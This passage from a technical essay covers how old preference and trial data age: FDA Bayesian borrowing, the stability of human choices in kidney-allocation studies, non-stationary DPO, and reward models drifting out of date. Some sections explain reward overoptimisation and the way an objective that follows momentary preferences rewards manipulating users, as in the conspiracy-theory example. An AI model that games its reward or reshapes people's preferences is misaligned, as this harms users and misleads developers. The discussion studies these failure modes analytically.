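In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials that uses Rebyota as the example of borrowing from an earlier trial of the same drug. The FDA accepted comments until 13 March, according to BioPharm International (2026), but it does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would contain recommendations, not binding rules.

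A company that wants to borrow past data must first explain why a trial without borrowing is not feasible and why the old data are relevant. It should then look for all the relevant evidence, including evidence that the treatment works less well than hoped or not at all. It should set its selection criteria before it searches, list the sources it left out and explain why. Otherwise it could borrow only from studies that happened to turn out well, and discounting the borrowed data later would not reveal the studies it had ignored.

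The company also has to state and justify how much it borrows. The FDA suggests reporting the effective sample size across the range of plausible trial results, including its average and maximum. Most readers learn very little from a technical setting such as the prior on a variance, but they can easily understand "70 extra patients in a trial of 262". In the guidance's example of borrowing too much, a children's trial uses adult results at full weight, so the adult data might meet the success criterion before any child enrolls.

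Sensitivity analyses should then show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors and amounts of borrowing. Before the trial, the company should simulate cases in which old and new data conflict, including one in which the treatment has no effect. After the trial, it should report the results at several strengths of borrowing. For Rebyota, the report would show both the 0.92 without borrowing and the 0.991 with it, making clear that the trial's success depended on the phase 2 data.

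In its guidance, the FDA writes that borrowing a randomised comparison usually requires fewer and more plausible assumptions than borrowing the results of a single group. Rebiotix did both in its model, and the second is harder to defend. The FDA also recommends reanalysing old data with the new trial's definitions where possible, but warns that reanalysis can exploit lucky results. Rebiotix realigned its phase 2 data with the phase 3 definitions after both trials had finished. The risk was limited because the FDA had asked for the change and the definitions already existed.

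The guidance does not settle how strictly a borrowing analysis should control false positives. The FDA can agree with a company on a design that is not tied to a fixed type I error rate, and it advises against using that rate to measure how much a prior contributes. A company borrows because it believes the earlier evidence of an effect, so a measure that assumes no effect contradicts the prior. Dynamic methods may also borrow less when the new data show little benefit. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) notes that the consequences of tying Bayesian decisions to such error rates are still unclear, and cites the statistician Frank Harrell's view that it causes confusion. Harrell argues that decision-makers need the probability that the treatment works, given the data. But that probability can be trusted only as far as the prior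 can, and for Rebyota, changing how the earlier data were borrowed moved it from 0.94 to 0.99.

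## Kidney allocation: whether people keep the same preferences

The outcomes in the Rebyota trials were fixed, but a judge who compares the same two answers again may choose differently. To measure drift, a developer therefore first needs to know how much people's choices vary even without drift.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured whether people keep the same preferences. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Researchers have proposed training AI systems on such answers so that decisions about scarce organs reflect what people think is fair.

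### The same patients, judged again

In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of patients. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life each patient would gain, how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. To make the repeats harder to recognise, the researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions.

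Of the 1,410 people who took part, many failed attention checks or dropped out. The analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average.

Response stability is how often a participant gave their more common answer to a repeated pair. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten scores 80%. On average, participants gave their less common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

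A rate of 20% is high compared with what guessing would produce. Someone who tossed a coin every time would usually give one answer more often than the other by chance, and would depart from that answer about 34% of the time over six presentations and 38% over ten. On the least stable pair, participants departed from their usual answer more than half as often as they would have by guessing.

A smaller project by some of the same researchers gave similar results. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and found that participants changed their answers to controversial cases 10% to 18% of the time. In one of the two experiments, 52 participants had to confirm each choice and reversed fewer than 2% of them when asked, so accidental clicks probably explain little of the change.

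Model stability measures whether a participant seemed to weigh the features in the same way from one session to the next. For each session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the participant's 60 choices. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs and corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

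If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, the stability is 0.7. The models would disagree somewhat even if a person's preferences never changed, because 60 choices are too few to estimate the importance of eight features precisely. But that error should be about the same whether the sessions are two days apart or eight. Agreement fell as the gap grew, which is evidence that preferences changed, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. Part of that correlation could come from participants who were still learning the task in the first session, since the longest gaps all start there.

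### Four groups of participants

The researchers divided the participants at the median of each measure, so "unstable" here means less stable than the typical participant.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | Participants | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then relied increasingly on the most important one |
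| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their importance |

Keswani and colleagues then trained a Bradley-Terry model on some of each participant's choices and tested it on that participant's remaining choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. When they instead fine-tuned one small language model, GPT-2, on everyone's pooled choices, the gap was 5 points, but the model made more errors for every group.

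The 16-point gap does not show that the models had gone out of date, since no model can reliably predict somebody who answers partly at random. To test for ageing, the researchers trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For models trained on the first, third or fourth session, errors in the least stable group increased with the number of comparisons since training. The increase for models trained on the second session narrowly missed statistical significance. For models from the first session, the researchers' regression implies a rise of roughly four points between the first ten and the last ten of 240 later comparisons. Over these few days, ageing reduced accuracy much less than inconsistency did. Some of the rise may reflect participants becoming careless, and so harder to predict, rather than changing their preferences.

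### Noise and a change of mind need different remedies

A participant may always prefer patient A but, through inattention, choose A only 80% of the time. Averaging over several answers reduces this noise. A single answer is right 80% of the time, the majority of three answers 90% and the majority of five 94%. The oldest answer is as informative as the newest, so a developer who discounted it would lose accuracy without any benefit.

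Now suppose the participant preferred A for the first three sessions and B for the last two, with the same amount of inattention. The majority of the five answers matches the current preference only about 35% of the time, while the latest answer alone still matches it 80% of the time. Old answers should count for less here, which is why some methods weight feedback by age.

| | Majority of five answers is right | Latest answer is right |
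|---|---|---|
| Preference never changed | 94% | 80% |
| Preference changed after the third answer | 35% | 80% |

Individual answers can be noisy without changing the average of a large panel. If the 100 judges in the blood pressure example misstated their preferences 20% of the time, about 32 of them would give a different answer when asked again. The expected share choosing the cautious answer would still be 70%, so a fall to 45% would need another explanation.

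Real inconsistency can do more harm than this. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Averaging more answers from the same people would not have corrected that, but it is unclear whether removing those raters would produce a better reward model.

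Developers can build either assumption into training. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model with a probability that each recorded preference has been reversed, and lets this probability vary from one comparison to another. This approach suits noisy feedback, but if people have really changed their minds, a method like this may treat the new preference as an error.

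### Why choices alone cannot tell them apart

In a hypothetical group, half the people prefer A and half prefer B. Everyone misstates their preference 20% of the time, and one person in ten changes their mind between two sessions. Only about 19% of the people who give different answers in the two sessions have changed their minds. If four in ten change their minds, the figure is 59%. A pair of different answers looks the same in both cases.

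Repeating the same pairs both within and between sessions helps to separate random switching from a lasting shift in preferences. When a person contradicts themselves within one session, the cause is probably noise, so any extra disagreement between sessions suggests that their preferences changed. Keswani and colleagues repeated pairs in both ways, but their measure of response stability combines the two.

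They argue that the instability was more than random noise because participants changed their answers more often in cases they found difficult, or when they used more features. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same link even for people whose preferences never change. The closer two options' scores are, the more often chance decides the choice. A fixed score difference of about 2.8 would produce a departure rate of 6%, and a difference of about 1.4 would produce a rate of 20%.

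Even a clear, lasting shift can have different causes. Participants who came to rely on a single feature may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues point out that both changes produce the same choices, although a developer should follow the first and probably ignore the second.

Fatigue can also make older answers better than recent ones, so a rule that always favours recent judgements can favour the worse ones. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites research in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning.

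Sometimes people have no preference to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in PRISM where one person's scores for the same answer differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real opinion, and in 14 had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed relevant at the time. They suggest excluding or down-weighting the first kind and asking better questions for the second. They could not tell the two apart from the scores alone and had to look at what people were rating.

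Developers can interpret a changed answer better if they ask the person why it changed. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated chatbot conversations and then rated 71 of them again about 44 hours later, almost the same interval as between the kidney sessions. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those, though the statistical evidence for the fall is weak, with so few people and a p-value of 0.045 on one of five measures. Participants in the kidney sessions learned nothing new about the patients, but one person in this study had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that the chatbot described, then learned that the employer had repealed it. Her later rating was better informed, and a developer would have good reason to prefer it.

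### From two weeks to two years

The kidney results cover at most two weeks, and participants who finished all five sessions took about eight days on average, whereas much old preference data is years old. The participants were lay people making hypothetical choices on one topic, and doctors who allocate real kidneys may be more consistent. Two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, and the people who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

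*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered a much longer period. It went back to 530 of the 1,500 people who had contributed to PRISM about 22 months earlier. Daily use of chatbots in this group had risen from 5% to 32%. The researchers showed participants the principles for AI behaviour that each had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences. When invited to edit it, 47% made changes, mostly small ones.

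This suggests that people's broad principles last, but it does not show how often they would change a particular choice. Someone can want honest, careful answers in both years and still switch from preferring the cautious answer about ibuprofen to preferring the direct one. People may also tend to agree with their own words when they see them again.

Kirk and colleagues also tested indirectly whether the old ratings were still useful. They used DPO to train a version of Llama 3.1 on everyone's 2023 ratings, then asked the returning participants to choose between four models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred this model's opening answer 28.5% of the time and the original Llama's 22.0% of the time. They preferred a version that also adapted to each person's own old ratings 31.8% of the time. The old feedback still helped, although much of the advantage came from longer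 answers.

The extra gain from using a person's own ratings was small, about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale after a full conversation, but it suggests that some individual tastes lasted nearly two years. Nobody judged the same pair of answers in both years, so we can't calculate a long-term equivalent of the kidney study's 6% to 20%. Any such figure would also need a baseline for noise, because even within a single trial, participants' ratings and rankings of the four models agreed on a favourite only 69% of the time.

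### Which of a person's preferences should count

Even if a developer knew that someone had really changed their mind, the best-weight formula from trial statistics would not settle how much the old answer should count. The formula measures error against the current value, which is the right target for a trial that estimates how patients fare today. But a person's current preference does not automatically deserve priority over an earlier one.

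*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both requests are sincere, and the assistant cannot satisfy both.

Carroll and colleagues make the problem precise by letting the reward for an action depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI system can influence. If R_θ(x) is the value of action x to a person in state θ, a developer could maximise any of these totals:

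initial preferences: Σ R_θ₀(x_t)

preferences at each moment: Σ R_θₜ(x_t)

final preferences: Σ R_θ_H(x_t)

Here t counts the steps, θ₀ is the person's state at the start and θ_H is their state at the end.

In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, and each further theory he sees scores +100. Over three steps, a system that maximises his preferences at each moment gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by converting him. A system that maximises his initial preferences would leave him alone. But if he were already a believer at the start, that system would keep him a believer, even if he later wanted something else.

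The researchers compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being changed |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
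| The person at each moment, if the AI does not alter how their preferences develop | May rule out almost any useful action |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Still allows quick manipulation, such as clickbait |
| One state of mind that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which one |
| Every state the person could reach, none of which may be worse off than without the AI | Often permits only doing nothing |

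The numbers alone are not enough to make the choice, because very different situations can have the same numbers. If Bob were a reluctant pupil and a tutor taught him to enjoy mathematics, most people would welcome the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct objective, but they note that people often help one another acceptably without one.

A developer deciding how much weight to give old preference data faces the same choice between people's earlier and later preferences. Full weight lets the earlier preferences count, while a heavy discount favors the later ones. If the judges in the blood pressure example changed their minds because they had good experiences with chatbots, that would be a reason to follow their new preference, but if they were simply swayed by a chatbot's confident tone, their earlier caution may deserve more weight. The developer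 would have to ask them why they changed their minds.

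## Discounting feedback by its age

A developer who wants a model to follow people's current preferences still has to decide how much each old comparison should count. The simplest rule is to weight comparisons only by age, with older ones counting for less. Son and colleagues built this rule into DPO and called the result non-stationary DPO, after the statistical term for a quantity that changes over time.

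### The loss

Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. In ordinary DPO, each comparison adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the recorded choice. Non-stationary DPO multiplies each of these terms by a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, raised to the age of the comparison:

loss = Σ γ^age × (−log p)

The formula is a power prior that weights each comparison by γ^age, where age is measured in time steps and the newest comparisons have age 0. The weight falls as a comparison gets older. The developer fixes γ in advance, so the weights do not depend on how well the old labels agree with the new ones.

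With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight every 13.5 steps, and one 50 steps old has about 8% of its original weight. If a developer collected equally many comparisons at each of 100 steps, the weights would add up to (1 − 0.95^100) / (1 − 0.95), or about 20 steps at full weight. But the error from chance would be about what 39 steps at full weight would give, because the weight is spread over many records.

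The length of a step matters as much as γ. At γ = 0.95, a four-year-old comparison keeps 8.5% of its weight if a step is a month, but only about 0.002% if a step is a week. In the blood pressure example, 70 of 100 four-year-old judgements and 18 of 40 new ones favour the cautious answer. With monthly steps, the cautious answer's combined share is 49% at γ = 0.95 and 54% at γ = 0.97, so a small change in γ changes which answer ranks higher.

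Only the relative weights matter. If all of a developer's comparisons are four years old, the discount shrinks every term of the loss by the same factor, so the same model still minimises the loss.

### The drift budget

To choose γ, a developer needs some idea of how much preferences have changed. Son and colleagues allow the change to be sudden or gradual but assume a known limit on its total size, often called a drift budget. Their theory covers a simplified policy in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of d features, such as length or politeness. If θ_t is the list of feature weights that describes people's preferences at step t, the assumption is:

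‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B

Each term is the distance that preferences moved in one step. People who change their minds and then change back use up the budget twice. Given B, the theory sets the discount at:

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

Son and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with 8 features and 100 steps, in which preferences drifted a total distance of about 3.14. The formula would give γ = 0.94 for this test, so the weights would add up to about 16 steps. Four times as much drift would halve that sum. With no drift, γ is 1 and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

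The theory measures error as the gap in expected reward, under today's preferences, between the trained policy and the best one. Son and colleagues derive a bound on this gap that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences do not change. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data with drift, compared with four times as much without it. The discount slows the rate because, for a fixed budget, quadrupling the number of steps only doubles the total weight.

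The bound cannot hold for every pattern of drift that the budget allows. Suppose preferences stay the same until the last label is collected, then shift by the full amount the budget allows before anyone uses the model. The labels are the same as if nothing had changed, so no weighting of them can correct for the shift, and collecting more of them beforehand would not reduce the error. The proof does not cover this case because one of its inequalities fails when the drift comes late. The rate is more plausible for drift that happens early or is spread evenly, provided that new comparisons arrive at every step, as the theory also assumes.

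Late drift is a problem for any method that stops collecting feedback. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a proof for a simple case in which the right action switches once, at a random time. A policy that never uses feedback on its actions makes errors in proportion to the number of rounds. Its best option is to switch halfway through, which still makes it wrong a quarter of the time on average. A policy that corrects itself after its first error makes about one mistake per switch.

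The developer also needs a basis for setting the budget. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift*, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options and has old data about each. They cite proofs that, without prior knowledge of the shift, no method can beat using new data alone in every case. Their algorithm therefore needs a limit on the shift for each option. Under their guarantee, old data about an inferior option stop helping once the discrepancy between old and new data reaches a third of the gap between that option and the best one.

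### Tests on simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters. They scored each trained model by how often its implied rewards ranked new pairs of answers in the same order as the current labels, but did not evaluate the text the models wrote.

One experiment used survey questions on global issues, with the share of people in each country who gave each answer, and copied the questions across 100 time steps. Labels followed American opinion for the first third, moved gradually towards opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and stayed there for the last third. Non-stationary DPO scored above 60% on the new country's preferences, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn the change itself, barely helped. The drift was large by design, since the experiment kept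 only answers whose shares differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries.

Another experiment simulated a sudden change by switching between two reward models. One labelled 10,000 pairs of answers up to a certain step, and the other did the labelling after that. In this and a similar experiment, non-stationary DPO scored up to 20 points higher than the methods that ignored the age of feedback. The gap was widest when the switch came late and the two sets of labels differed on most pairs.

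A gap of this kind is unsurprising. If the switch comes at step 81 of 100 and reverses 90% of preferences, only 28% of the labels agree with the new preferences. At γ = 0.95, the last 20 steps get 65% of the weight, which raises the weighted share that agrees to 68%. When the switch reversed 70% of preferences or fewer, the two methods did about equally well. Real preferences may change much less than that. In the kidney sessions run by Keswani and colleagues, people departed from their usual answer only 6% to 20% of the time, and some of those departures were noise.

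Without any drift, non-stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO, and Son and colleagues conclude that developers can use it safely without knowing whether preferences have changed. This is reasonable for a dataset as large as theirs. At γ = 0.95, 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over 100 steps have the same error from chance as about 3,900 at full weight, which was apparently enough. But a language with only 740 comparisons, like those in the earlier Llama 3 calculation, would have the equivalent of fewer than 300. The test set had 500 pairs, so each score has a typical error of about 2 points, and a small loss would have been hard to detect.

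The similar experiment used a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. Its labels came from a helpfulness score before the switch and a safety score afterwards. Here Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch:

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − step of the switch)

For a switch at step 81, γ is 0.76, and every label from before the switch has less than 1% of the weight of the newest ones. Setting γ with this formula in effect builds in knowledge of which labels to ignore. A developer with real data would rarely know the date of a change, and there might not be a single date. The other two experiments used γ = 0.95 throughout, so they are better evidence of how the method would perform in practice.

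### Sliding windows

A sliding window, the older and simpler alternative, keeps every comparison from the last w steps at full weight and discards the rest. For steady drift over a long history, the two methods can be equivalent. A window of 39 steps has the same error from chance as γ = 0.95, and the average age of the data is 19 steps in both, so the bias is the same too.

They differ after a sudden change. The table shows the share of total weight on labels from after the change, assuming a long history and the same number of labels at each step.

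| Steps since the change | Window of 39 steps | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 51% | 64% |
| 30 | 77% | 79% |
| 39 | 100% | 86% |

The exponential discount responds faster at first, but some outdated labels keep a little weight for a long time. A window drops them completely after enough steps.

Son and colleagues compared the two methods only on the artificial data, where preferences were stable for the last third of the period. A model trained on a 33-step window, which covered exactly that stable third, reached about the same accuracy as one trained with non-stationary DPO but needed more training. Longer windows did worse because they included conflicting labels, and the model learned more slowly with a 10-step window.

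The discount was less sensitive to its setting and kept accuracy above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. That range may be so wide mainly because the task was easy. At γ = 0.5, the 2,000 comparisons give as much random error as 60 at full weight, and 60 were evidently enough to learn eight feature weights, but a language model has far more to learn.

### Judgements that last

Tests on real, dated ratings have produced different results from the simulations. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, used more than 100 million ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to films over six years. To predict each customer's later ratings from earlier ones, he tested exponential discounts at various rates in two kinds of model. Predictions improved as he weakened the discount and were best with no discount.

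Customers' tastes shifted, and the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004. But many old preferences persisted, and old ratings also showed which films appeal to the same people, which can stay true even when individual tastes change. Because each customer had rated few films, the information lost by discounting old ratings outweighed the error it removed.

Koren kept all the ratings and modeled the change directly. A simple version of his model predicts a rating by adding together the overall average, the customer's generosity, the film's popularity, and how well the film suits the customer's taste. He let generosity, popularity and taste change over time but kept the film's characteristics fixed. If a customer starts giving three stars to films that would once have earned four, the model can treat this as a stricter standard and still learn from the old ratings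 which films the customer liked best.

People who judge chatbots have become stricter in a similar way. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models that had not changed. "Both are bad" made up 17% of the votes, and its share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. In the 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting does not fully explain the increase.

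But the ranking of the models did not change. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend (standard error 0.13 points a month). An old vote for one model over another was therefore about as good as a new one, while an old vote that both answers were bad reflected a different standard. A discount based on age would give both kinds of vote the same weight.

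The stable ranking is an average over the questions visitors chose to ask. Views on one topic, such as medicines, could have changed without changing the ranking.

The right weight also depends on the number of old votes, not just their age. A 95% interval for the trend in these figures runs to about 0.25 points a month in either direction, or 3 points a year. Suppose the true drift is that large and a developer has 100 votes from a year ago on a pair of models. By the best-weight formula from trial statistics, each should count for 74% of a new vote. With 10,000 such votes, each should count for only 3%, because chance error is then small and drift is the main problem. A monthly discount of 0.95 would give each old vote a weight of 54% in both cases.

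For the verdicts that did drift, Chen and colleagues found a better remedy than discounting. Because the rise was similar for all the models, they could use votes on other unchanged models to estimate how strict voters were each month, then subtract that effect. This cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19 without reducing the weight of any vote.

Turning ratings into comparisons can remove the effect of a rater's changing standards, even when they change within minutes. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used continuous ratings from 50 people who had watched computer-controlled players learn three games, for five or ten minutes per game. Similar behaviour often got very different ratings at different times, possibly because people first rewarded exploration and later expected results. Ji and Chen divided each session into windows of ten ratings, covering about five seconds,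 and turned ratings into preferences only within each window. They kept both early and late windows.

With ratings from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, the method trained better players than the raw ratings did, and removing the windows made the players worse. With ratings from all 50 people, the method did slightly worse than raw ratings in one of the games. The windows correct for changing standards but not for careless raters.

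### Selective forgetting

Newer methods try to discard only the evidence that is out of date. Suppose a user who wanted short answers now wants long ones but still prefers a formal tone. A window or an age discount weakens the evidence about both length and tone, so the system has to relearn the unchanged preference for formality.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, designed a system that avoids this. It chooses one of several language models' answers for each user and then sees the user's rating of that answer. A small network predicts the rating from a list of features, g, and a matrix M records how uncertain the system is about each combination of features. Uncertainty normally only falls as ratings arrive. In PEARL, if a prediction error is larger than the running average for that user, the system raises the uncertainty again, but only for the features involved:

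M ← M + η × error² × g gᵀ

The number η (eta) sets how strongly it reacts. The higher uncertainty makes the system more likely to try answers with those features, so it can learn what the user wants now.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM's ratings of answers from 21 language models. After a moderate simulated change in preferences, PEARL scored 3 to 10 points higher than sliding windows and uniform discounts, and 4 points higher than a simpler system that always chose the answer with the best predicted rating. When preferences stayed the same, PEARL did about as well as the simpler system.

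The PEARL experiment used ratings from real people but simulated a change in their preferences by inverting some of the rewards. The change was severe enough that models trained on the old ratings and never updated scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 for choosing at random. By contrast, when Kirk and colleagues went back to PRISM participants after 22 months, a model trained on the old ratings still did better than the original model. PEARL also needs a new rating after each answer, so a developer who has only a stored dataset cannot use it in place of age weights.

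*PREFER* (2026), which adapts summaries of product reviews to each reader, also relies on simulated drift. The simulated reader's interest shifts steadily from one aspect of a product to another, and the system lags because it receives feedback only after each summary.

### The missing test

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested non-stationary DPO on human labels with real dates. Suitable data are scarce. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the datasets available to researchers typically contain only the prompts, answers and label. The Chatbot Arena log that Chen and colleagues used includes dates but not the text of the prompts and answers, so nobody could train a language model on it.

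A convincing test would use comparisons collected over several years, with their text and dates. Researchers would train models on the early years with different values of γ, choose the best value on the following year's labels and measure accuracy on the year after that. The values tested should include γ = 1 (no discount), which worked best on the Netflix ratings. The test should also report results by topic, because a single γ could improve answers about fast-changing subjects while discounting good evidence about other subjects.

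## Old labels on an earlier model's answers

A judgement can still be valid years after models have stopped giving the kind of answer it concerns. If the judges in the blood pressure example rejected the direct answer because it got a drug interaction wrong, they would reject it again today, and an age discount would discard good evidence. Their judgements mislead only when a reward model applies them to a new model's accurate direct answers.

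### Why a reward model depends on the answers it learned from

A reward model is most accurate on the kinds of answer that are common in its training data. Suppose the 100 old judgements covered 100 different pairs, each with one cautious and one direct answer. The direct answer contained the error in 80 pairs, and 80% of the judges of those pairs preferred the cautious answer. The direct answer was accurate in the other 20, and only 30% of the judges of those pairs preferred the cautious one. Overall, 70 of the 100 judges chose the cautious answer, as before.

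A reward model that can detect the error will learn to rank the cautious answer above flawed direct answers and below accurate ones. But checking a drug interaction takes medical knowledge, and a weaker reward model may detect only whether an answer is cautious or direct. Its best fit to the labels is then to score every cautious answer 0.85 points above every direct one, which reproduces the overall 70% preference for cautious answers and is right on average for the old model's answers.

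Now suppose that 14 out of 15 of the new model's direct answers are accurate. Judges would then prefer the cautious answer only a third of the time. The weaker reward model would still give the cautious answer a higher score, and training on those scores would make the new model less likely to give the direct answers most people want.

A more capable reward model reduces this problem but may not remove it, because a single score per answer cannot represent every pattern of preference. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores fit all three choices. The best-fitting scores then depend on how often each pair appears in the data, which depends on which model wrote the answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends training a model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one people will prefer. In theory this model's predictions do not depend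 on which model wrote the answers, but with limited data they will be less reliable for kinds of answer that are rare in its training data.

### How training seeks out the errors

Training makes these errors more harmful than they would be if they fell at random on the policy's answers. It makes high-scoring answers more probable, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. If a policy writes 100 equally good answers and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring answer will score about 2.5 points above the average despite being no better.

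If the answers also differ in true quality, with the same standard deviation as the errors, about half of the winner's lead will be real. If the errors are three times as large, only a tenth will be real. Errors are likely to be largest on answers unlike any in the training data, and training moves the policy towards such answers whenever the reward model overrates them. The score then keeps rising while quality, as people would judge it, stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

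*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows the process in a toy problem where the policy chooses points on a plane instead of writing text. A very small reward model trained on points from the starting policy ranked those points well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose at first and then declined.

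*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, testing new versions on randomly chosen users for a week. On users' conversations, version 12 won 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons with its predecessor, when successful versions usually won 50% to 65%. But the people who chatted with version 12 engaged 2.9% less than those who had the existing model. On Meta's internal conversations, version 12 won only 43.7% of the comparisons. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. Engagement is an imperfect measure of quality, since people can spend longer with a chatbot without getting better answers, but it was what Meta wanted the reward model to predict.

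### Collecting new comparisons as the model changes

The direct remedy is to keep collecting human feedback on the latest model's answers. Meta did this for its Llama 2 chat models, training five versions in turn on human feedback. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones from the latest models before each round of training, because a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on answers unlike those it has seen.

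Meta had about 1.5 million older comparisons from public datasets and 1.4 million of its own. It kept some of the public comparisons in the training mix after its own data arrived. It saw no harm from them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit.

Dropping old answers did cause trouble at another stage. Meta trained the third version only on answers from the second that the reward model had scored highly, and it wrote rhyming verse worse than earlier versions had. *Llama 2* reports that adding the best answers from all previous versions fixed this, but gives no figures. The missing material was model answers, not human judgements, but it was missing for the same reason, that Meta had kept only the latest round.

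Meta's character model provides more detailed evidence on how quickly comparisons go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained four reward models, each on all the data up to a different date in 2024, and tested each one on every batch. The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer that the human judges had preferred, where guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
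|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Accuracy dropped by about 15 points on the next batch and then hardly changed, whereas an age discount assumes a gradual decline. When judges chatted with the characters live instead of reading finished conversations, accuracy on later batches was only 50% to 55%.

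Some of the drop may not be real. If a reward model was tested on pairs it had trained on, it could have memorised them. Nie and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they kept the test pairs out of training and one person judged each pair. Training raised accuracy only from 59% to 60%. This suggests that individual judgements were noisy and that 72% to 75% overstates how well the reward models had learned people's tastes.

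The table does show that adding new batches did not damage accuracy on old ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to their labelling guidelines, which they changed as little as possible. They do not report results for a reward model trained only on the newest batch, so the table cannot show whether the old comparisons improved accuracy on new answers.

They also tested whether the age of the prompts matters. They ran reinforcement learning twice from the same model, once with conversations from users of the latest version and once with conversations from earlier versions. Training on the recent conversations led to 10.6% more user engagement. These prompts had no human labels, so the result is about how quickly the conversations themselves had become unrepresentative.

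### Reweighting the old comparisons

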